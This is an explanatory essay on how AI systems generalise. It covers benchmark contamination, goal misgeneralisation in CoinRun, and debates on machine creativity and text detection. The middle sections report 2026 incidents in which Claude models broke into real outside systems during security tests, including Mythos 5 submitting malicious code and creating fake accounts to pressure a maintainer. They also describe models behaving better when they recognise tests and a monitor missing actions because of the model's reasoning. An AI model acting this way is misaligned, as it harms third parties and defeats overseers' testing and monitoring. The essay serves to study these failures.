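Developers could also have prepared their models for this kind of game once the format was public. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with the earlier grid puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. Even a hidden puzzle is then likely to resemble something in the training data. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

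Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and hasn't explained the model's large gain on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that gain with the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

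Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring much lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader, though far smaller, gains on Witness. The Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on, but they suggest that Opus 5's improvement on interactive puzzles in general is smaller than its gain on ARC-AGI-3 would imply.

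Specialised preparation can help. Entries in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition are built for the competition's games and run offline, and the winning team scored 72.56%.

Practice on the genre still can't supply the rules of a private game. Training on thousands of puzzle games can teach an agent that keys often move things and that matching patterns often matter, but the agent still has to discover what each key does in this game and what counts as winning, within roughly the number of moves a person needs. The private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models carry a small risk of leaking, because the models run on their developers' servers. Unless the games leaked, Astra must have learned the rules during play. Training on the genre doesn't rule out real adaptation, and the human testers had presumably played games before too.

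The scores don't show how far this ability extends beyond such games. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports ARC Prize's caution that the test is limited, that its environments are closed, and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. The player doesn't know the rules or the goal, but much else is fixed. Unlike a driver in a power cut, the player can count on every game to pause until the next move, offer only a handful of actions, and have a solution that people have found.

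What an agent learns in a game also stays in its context. The run doesn't change the model's weights, so another copy of the model would have to discover the rules again. Saved notes can carry the knowledge over if the harness supplies them at the right moment. To build the knowledge into the model, developers have to change the weights, which brings back the problem of forgetting.

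## What goes wrong when an agent misjudges the situation it is in?

An agent that works out how to win an ARC-AGI-3 game is also doing what the designers want. Outside such games, an agent may keep all its skill in a new setting and use it to do something nobody wanted.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

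Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. Going right was a shortcut like those image classifiers learn, except that it replaced the goal instead of the label.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both produce a low score, so their definition also considers the path τ that the agent takes, and asks which of two hypotheses explains it better:

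p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over goals R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed behaviours d that have no goal. Each η is how plausible that goal or behaviour was beforehand. If the reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, all to the right. If it chose each direction at random, the probability of that path would be 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If it were equally likely to be heading for either end, and stepped towards its goal 90% of the time, the probability would be about 17%. Having a goal therefore explains the path much better than random choice does. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't require the network to want anything.

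An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.5%). The trained agent often went right past the coin.

That agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, which taught it to handle new obstacles, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. The remedy is easy to apply, but someone first has to notice that two different goals coincide in the training data.

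### Security tests connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It announced three on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, added the fourth and analysed the first three in depth.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access.

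Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while trying to reach its fictional target. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter that company's database. After the test environment shut down its target machine, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system nearby. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name almost matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work, and the model then attacked a third party.

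All of these models had kept their skill, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

### Did the models simply mistake the world?

In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

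To test the explanation for Mythos 5, the researchers showed each result the model had received from its tools separately to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

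Part of this gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not received the prompt stating that there was no internet access. But many weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its surroundings are real, and each sign it sees is twice as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. Ten independent signs would multiply the odds by 1,024, from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and raise the probability to about 91%. The signs Mythos 5 saw were not independent, since one elaborate simulation could have produced them all. Even so, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and, once it had reached the internet, never systematically tested whether that internet was real.

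If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with added technical signs that the network was real. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not publish the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

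Mistaken belief explains more of what the internal research model did. It backed off in every replay when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, and in none when the statement was that they were simulated. But the model's own investigation was biased. In 75% of replays, it concluded that the internet was a simulation, even though fresh copies of the model judged two-thirds of the evidence to be signs of a real system.

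Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the company as real, but it wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise and that access was therefore permitted. In replays, it interacted with the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of those interactions only read data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

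### Telling the model that the target is a person

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that had deliberately given models internet access to find out what they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

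In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this incident with simulated tools. They edited the compacted summary of the model's history from just before the attack, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. With more than about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay that included all 16.

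The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. This greatly reduced the attacks, whereas information about the victim had made no difference. The model attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 31%.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

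This is hard to explain as a simple mistake about the world, but it also doesn't show that the model firmly believed something and ignored it. The edited summary still contained older material that contradicted the additions, and the model may have resolved the contradiction differently while working than when answering a question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks.

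A warning also works better when it is recent. In Anthropic's replays of its own incident, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had received, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This may partly explain why Anthropic's flat statement worked and the 16 edits to AISI's summary didn't.

### What the models may have learned in training

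Anthropic suspects that its models are biased towards assuming that they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments were simulated. Like the position of the coin, the assumption would then be reliable throughout training and wrong in use. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds, correct in those cases, that a website or application was fake.

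Finishing the task and doing what the developers want also usually coincide in training. Anthropic had designed some environments to separate the two, by making a task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. These environments serve much the same purpose as the randomly placed coins. Anthropic left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of these environments averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1.

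CoinRun may not be the right comparison for everything Mythos 5 did. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments also rewarded some models for cheating, in which case those models learned the behavior that was rewarded. Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training. Langosco and colleagues could test their explanation by moving the coin in training, but AISI had no access to the Claude training process. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about causes as indirect.

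### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's pre-release tests showed no sign of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed evidence that it was simulated with evidence that it was real.

AISI has since built 100 simulated scenarios of this kind and run eight models through them. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined its reasoning when it did not:

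| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
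| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. It may have scored zero because its capability is limited, just as a CoinRun agent may die before it can run past the coin.

Recognising a test can distort such scores in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its score of 32% hard to interpret. In a similar simulation by Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only when they had correctly stated that the environment was fake.

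A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger. The possibility of being in a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs. It came up much more often with the newer Claude models, which also attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. In the replays of the July incident that they read, Opus 5.5 generally did not attack once it suspected a test. UK AISI had already met this problem in April 2026. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but the institute could not rule out that the models behaved well because they had recognised the evaluation.

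Anthropic found more direct evidence by varying the apparent audience in an experiment. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply. The experiment did not test whether the model attacks.

Some arithmetic shows how much recognition could matter. If a model behaves well in all n independent runs of a test, the highest rate of misconduct compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

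r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model behaves well in all of 100 independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%. But if it recognised the test in 90 of those runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other ten provide evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't recognise a test. For ten runs the limit is 26%, and even that applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Real use involves a different distribution of situations, so running the same test more often cannot show how the model will behave there.

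Testers can try to make their simulations more convincing, but capable agents are good at finding clues. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that AISI placed in an isolated environment in April 2026. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

Developers can also monitor models in real use, without a simulation. But a model's mistaken account of its situation can mislead a monitor too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, since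 some models have produced the same description in real use.

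## Does a fixed training distribution make machine expression different in kind?

Better data, tools and training have reduced many of models' failures outside their training distribution. Some biologists and philosophers think a deeper limit will remain. One version of their argument is that a machine can use only what it has already learned, while a person responds to a world that keeps changing, so machines' writing, drawings and proofs differ in kind from people's.

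Expression here means making something, such as a sentence, a picture or a proof, that conveys content to other people. A difference in kind is one that more data, computation or better training of the same sort could not remove. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A trained model's output comes from its learned distribution.
2. Past data fix that distribution, and it stays the same once training ends.
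3. A model can therefore express only what its data already contained, perhaps rearranged.
4. Human expression answers to an open world, which keeps producing situations and meanings that nobody listed in advance.
5. So machine expression differs in kind from human expression.

The claim that machine expression is different in kind could be about the product, meaning that people can make some works that no model can. It could be about the process, meaning that a model has no way of responding to anything new, even if its works look the same as ours. Or it could be about the author, meaning that nobody behind a model's output intends it or answers for it. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, separates the creativity of a work from the agency of its creator. Someone can type many prompts and choose the final picture, yet work mainly within the options the system offered. The picture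 may be original even if that person contributed little to it, so evidence about works can't settle who, if anyone, is their author.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give one of the most developed arguments for a difference in kind. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a can of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can drive a car, serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete list of such uses, because they depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing. They also argue that nobody can deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an object is heavy enough to be a paperweight doesn't tell you whether it has a corner sharp enough to crack coconuts.

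On their account, an algorithm works by deduction from an ontology, a list of objects, properties and operations that somebody defined beforehand. It can combine the items on the list in new ways, as a child combines Lego bricks, but it cannot go beyond the list, as the child can with scissors and sticky tape. They anticipate the objection that deep networks find patterns nobody programmed, and answer that designers still choose the variables, the training set-up and the function that training maximises, so the ontology is there implicitly.

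In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) uses a distinction that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where most problems are not and information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading, much as in Knightian uncertainty. Jaeger argues that every algorithm exists in a small world made up of its code, data and computer, "a closed world that it cannot escape". In his view, cameras and robot arms don't change this, because people have to design the interface, whereas an organism grows its own senses.

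Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that before solving a problem, an agent has to decide which features of its situation are relevant. If it decides by searching a list of features, something must first determine what goes on the list. That is another problem of relevance, which needs another list, and so on without end. They conclude that organisms must judge relevance without using an algorithm. Organisms have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things good or bad for them. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program could imitate the results of these judgments.

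For text, the Lego comparison counts against the argument. Every English book is a combination of a few dozen characters, and authors don't need to alter those characters to write something new. A list of all finite strings would include every description of a screwdriver's uses that anyone will ever write, but it would not show which descriptions are true or useful. If machines have a special limit here, it must be in how they choose among strings.

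The regress shows that no agent can settle relevance by explicit search at every level, but stopping it doesn't require anything mysterious. Jaeger's example is a bacterium, which distinguishes food from poison using mechanisms that evolution built. Training similarly gives a network weights that determine which parts of an input affect its output. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the training served somebody else's goal, whereas the bacterium's mechanisms serve its own survival. That difference may be important, but it concerns whose goal is served, and it would remain even if the training distribution changed every day.

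### Impossible, or not yet possible?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith apply the open-world premise to training data. They write that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". They argue that brains and conversations are complex systems, and that no mathematical model can predict such systems well enough. They conclude that a machine with human-level intelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

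In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith conflate two meanings of "cannot". The "Epistemic Cannot" means that nobody currently knows a method for modelling complex systems, while the "Logical Cannot" means that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the logical kind, and compare it to the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved this impossible by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They argue that existing methods and research projects fall short, which at most supports the epistemic claim. Rapaport adds that a textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

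He also doubts that a machine needs a perfect model. People drive and hold conversations with very incomplete models of the world, and a model that left nothing out would be too complicated to act on. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots trained largely on web text now respond appropriately in a very wide range of conversations, though not in all.

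Rapaport's distinction also bears on the argument about screwdrivers. Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They support their conclusion with examples and the premise that algorithms only deduce from a fixed ontology, not with a proof like Gödel's. His theorem also doesn't show that people can prove whatever a given system cannot. Roli and colleagues accept that researchers can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it missed, but say that researchers will never finish doing so.

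### Every string has some probability

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can in principle produce any text up to its maximum length, including poems and proofs that were not in its training data, unless rounding in the computer's arithmetic reduces a probability to zero. The claim that a model can express only what its data contained is therefore false if it means that the model gives everything else a probability of zero.

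The software that picks the tokens can exclude some of them. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which the older model GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. With a threshold of 95%, the software keeps "is" and discards every other token, so the model could never continue the prompt with "was". But this limit comes from a setting that the user can often switch off, not from the training data.

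The fact that a model gives every possible text a nonzero probability is a weak reply on its own, since a program that picks tokens at random can also produce any poem. Defenders can restate their claim to say that a model could produce great new works in theory, but the chance is so small that it never will. Suppose a good new poem has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 10%. The poem's probability is then 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody will ever see it. If a prompt raises each token's probability to 90%, the poem's probability becomes 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

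The probability of any one poem understates a model's chance of writing a good new one, because many different poems would do. If 10⁹⁸ equally good new poems each had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the model would write one of them about once in every hundred attempts. Training and prompting can both raise the total probability of good new works, so a shortage of such works would be a difference of degree unless something prevented training from raising that probability far enough.

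### What arrives after training

Step 2 leaves out the model's context. A model with frozen weights can still use information that arrives after training, like the rules of the newly invented card game. If a couple who met last month tell a chatbot their story and ask for a wedding speech, the speech will contain events that no training set included. An agent with tools can also run an experiment and use the result. Jaeger would point out that people built those tools, which is true, but the model still receives new information through them.

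The training data also do not have to consist of past human expression. As with the invented grid puzzles, developers can train a model on its own successful solutions, including ones that no person wrote.

People learn from finite experience too. What someone says depends on a brain shaped by their past and on what is in front of them. People keep forming lasting memories, which a model with frozen weights does not. But a person with severe amnesia, who can no longer form such memories, can still talk about something that happened a minute ago. Few of us would say the amnesia had made their expression different in kind.

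Roli and colleagues object that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, while an organism also acts from its own internal organisation. However, two models with different training will respond differently to the same prompt, so a model's output also depends on its internal state, which its history produced.

### Generating from an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves a theorem that bears on whether a learner with finitely many examples can do more than repeat them. The paper treats a language as any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, which may be infinitely long, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, an algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback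 on whether its outputs are valid. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the adversary's language.

Generating new strings from a language is easier than identifying the language. Suppose the strings are integers, and the candidate languages are "all integers" and "every integer from a upwards", for each possible a. The adversary has revealed −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the algorithm guesses "every integer from −1 upwards", the adversary can reveal −2, and can reveal a lower number after each new guess of this kind. If the algorithm never makes such a guess, the adversary can continue with 3, 4, 5 and so on, and the algorithm will be wrong forever. So no method can identify the language in every case. To generate from the language, the algorithm only has to name an integer larger than any it has seen, because that integer belongs to every candidate that fits the examples.

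Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible in general, even for quite simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Their algorithm keeps a set of provisional languages that fit the examples and moves to narrower ones as more examples arrive. They also proved that for a finite list, a number of examples known in advance is always enough. For infinite lists, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm will eventually generate correctly.

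The algorithm can be correct yet cover only a small part of the language. In the example with numbers, if the language is "all whole numbers", a generator that always names a larger one will never produce a negative number. Machine-learning researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that the share of the language the original algorithm covers can shrink to zero.

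Other algorithms do better. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) summarise their earlier proof that one algorithm can always cover at least half of the language, meaning that its share of the first n strings in a ranking does not fall below half in the long run. In general no algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary reveals one string for each one the algorithm outputs and can reach about half of the language's strings first. If the algorithm outputs nine strings per turn, the benchmark rises to 90%.

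A generator with good overall coverage can still leave gaps that keep growing. It might miss ten strings in a row around the thousandth and a hundred in a row around the millionth, with little effect on its overall share. Kleinberg and Wei found that for some lists of candidate languages, any algorithm that eventually stops making errors can be forced to leave such gaps. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a large class of generators cannot achieve both full breadth and eventual validity when the languages cannot be identified. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that a generator that has to cover the important strings promptly may need to produce a few invalid ones.

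These limits give some support to the worry that a reliable generator will leave out parts of the language. But they come from incomplete information and hold however much computing power the learner has. A person with only the same examples and the same list would face them too, so they can't show that people and machines differ.

Defenders of the argument can object more strongly that the true language has to be on a list fixed beforehand, which is itself a closed-world assumption. The list can be very broad, such as every language that a standard type of formal grammar can define, but an open world might produce something that isn't on it. Researchers have begun to relax this requirement. Under certain conditions, the algorithm in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) can handle examples that fit no language on the list. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) compares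 how often the generator's outputs and the examples fall outside a given language on the list. If 5 of 1,000 examples and 20 of the generator's outputs fall outside it, the generator's regret is 15. Both papers still measure success against the list, so the objection still has some force.

### New mathematics

The theorem concerns idealised learners, but since May 2026 there has also been direct evidence from real models. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can have many such pairs because many of the steps between its points have the same length. A step of 5 across is as long as one of 3 across and 4 up, and there are 12 steps of this length, counting every direction. If we shrink the grid by a factor of five, they all have length one. At the best scale, a grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs,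 for some constant c. The c/log log n term shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent would approach 1 in this way for even the best arrangements.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The grid comes from a simple number system, the complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. The model's proof uses an infinite sequence of larger number systems, called number fields, in which the number of steps of length one grows exponentially. Mapped back onto the plane, these systems give at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero. In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture.

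Most of the proof's parts were old. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences of number fields and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number fields grow in this problem, where, as Alon and colleagues note, most experts probably believed the conjecture was true. If this makes the proof a mere rearrangement of the model's training data, then a great deal of human mathematics is mere rearrangement too. The proof also doesn't seem to have been a lucky accident of one model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working offline after the announcement, reached the same central idea in a 22-page draft.

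Another result, from July 2026, is short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a few complex numbers into equally many others using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible in a small area around any point. The conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible. Anthropic's model Fable helped to find this counterexample:

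F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, 1 + xy is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a blind search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. For a typical map of this size, keeping the determinant constant requires 1,329 coefficients to be zero, while a polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables.

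These two results refute the claims that a model can only repeat its training data and that it cannot produce valuable work that no person has produced. They also challenge the argument of Roli and colleagues, who used mathematics as an example of creativity that algorithms lack and described a mathematician's insight as "not algorithmic". Roli and colleagues can still say that the model reached its proof without an insight, but that is a claim about the process rather than about what algorithms can produce.

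Jaeger is in a stronger position, because in 2023 he already accepted that algorithms may outperform people at long, intricate proofs. Mathematics is a small world in his sense, since the rules determine whether a proof is correct. That makes it unusually favourable to machines, and success there doesn't show that a model can write a great novel, which nobody has a procedure for checking. Still, Erdős's question mentions only points and distances and gives no indication that number fields are relevant, yet the model's written reasoning described them as deserving "a closer look". Whatever the process was, it did part of what Jaeger and colleagues call judging relevance.

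### Agency, meaning and authorship

The mathematical results are little evidence about agency. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and many of AI's other successes in mathematics have also been on his problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Jaeger claims that an algorithm always acts on somebody else's behalf, and an algorithm could answer any number of other people's questions correctly without contradicting him. Misdirected agents are a harder case for his claim. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, which was not what its designers wanted. Jaeger could reply that its behaviour still came from a reward they had chosen, and that the agent had no stake in the outcome.

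Whether a model's words have meaning is also a separate matter. Jaeger sides with Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. Their argument rests on the view that a sentence's meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate and how a listener interprets it. A correct proof doesn't show that a model's words have meaning in this sense, because a proof checker also works on form alone. But they also described the stitching as haphazard, and a haphazard process would be very unlikely to produce the Jacobian counterexample. Many models now also train on pictures and observe the effects of programs they run, so their words have some connection to things other than words. Philosophers can still dispute whether that is enough for meaning.

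The Jacobian result shows how complicated authorship can be. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Levent Alpöge, in announcing the counterexample, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the answer. For Cao, human authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shaped the work as it developed, and whether that person could have rejected the system's direction and changed course. By that standard, asking a question and accepting the reply would probably not make someone an author, but steering the search through many exchanges might, even if the model wrote every line.

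None of these three claims depends on a fixed training distribution. If a developer retrained a model every night on the day's events, its training distribution would no longer be fixed, but Jaeger would still deny that the model had goals of its own, Bender and colleagues could still deny that it meant anything, and Cao would still ask whose reasons had shaped the work.

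## What do comparisons of human and machine work show?

If machine expression differed in kind from human expression, the difference might be visible in the works. Researchers have looked for it in essays, stories, drawings and lists of uses for a rope. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) draw a contrast close to that between closed and open worlds. They treat text from language models as a single compact distribution and human writing as everything outside it.

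### Human writing as the outlier

Programs that distinguish machine text from human text are usually classifiers trained on examples of both. Zeng and colleagues argue that this training makes a closed-world assumption about people. A developer can collect text from most popular models, but no sample of human writing covers every author, genre and subject.

Suppose that half of all human writing is fiction, but fiction makes up only 0.5% of the human texts in the training data. If half of all texts are human-written, both in training and in use, a classifier that labels every human story as machine-made gets only 0.25% of the training texts wrong for that reason, but 25% of the texts in use.

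The paper's main theorem generalises this. Let P(x) be the probability of text x in the human part of the training data, and P̂(x) its probability in human writing at large. The mismatch between them is

D = Σₓ P̂(x)² / P(x) − 1

which is zero if the two agree and about 49 in the fiction example. Let q be the share of all texts that are human. For any small amount Δ, there is a classifier whose training loss is within Δ of the lowest possible, but whose loss in use is above the lowest possible by more than 0.9 q (D + 1) Δ. In the example, that is about 23 times Δ.

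The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The proof also doesn't depend on any fact specific to people, so it applies equally, with the roles reversed, to a detector whose developer sampled too few language models.

To avoid having to describe human writing, Zeng and colleagues borrow methods from OOD detection. Their main one, DeepSVDD, uses a network that turns each text x into a list of numbers φ(x). It computes the average c of the machine-written texts, then trains the network to pull those texts towards c:

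L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

The detector labels a new text as human if it lands far from c. In practice, the team added a second loss that pulls texts of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. This loss needs labelled human texts, so the full detector did learn from human writing.

They tested it on a collection of text from 27 language models and from human authors in ten domains. The AUROC was 98.3% and the FPR95 was 8.9%. Without the second loss, the figures were 93.7% and 33.7%, still better than the 89.0% and 75.8% of an ordinary two-way classifier. When they instead trained on human text and treated machine text as the outlier, again without the second loss, the AUROC fell to 69.6%, so machine text in this collection is easier to enclose than human text.

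The average distances between texts fit the same picture:

| Pair of texts | Unaltered text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Two machine texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Two human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| One of each | 1.60 | 0.79 |

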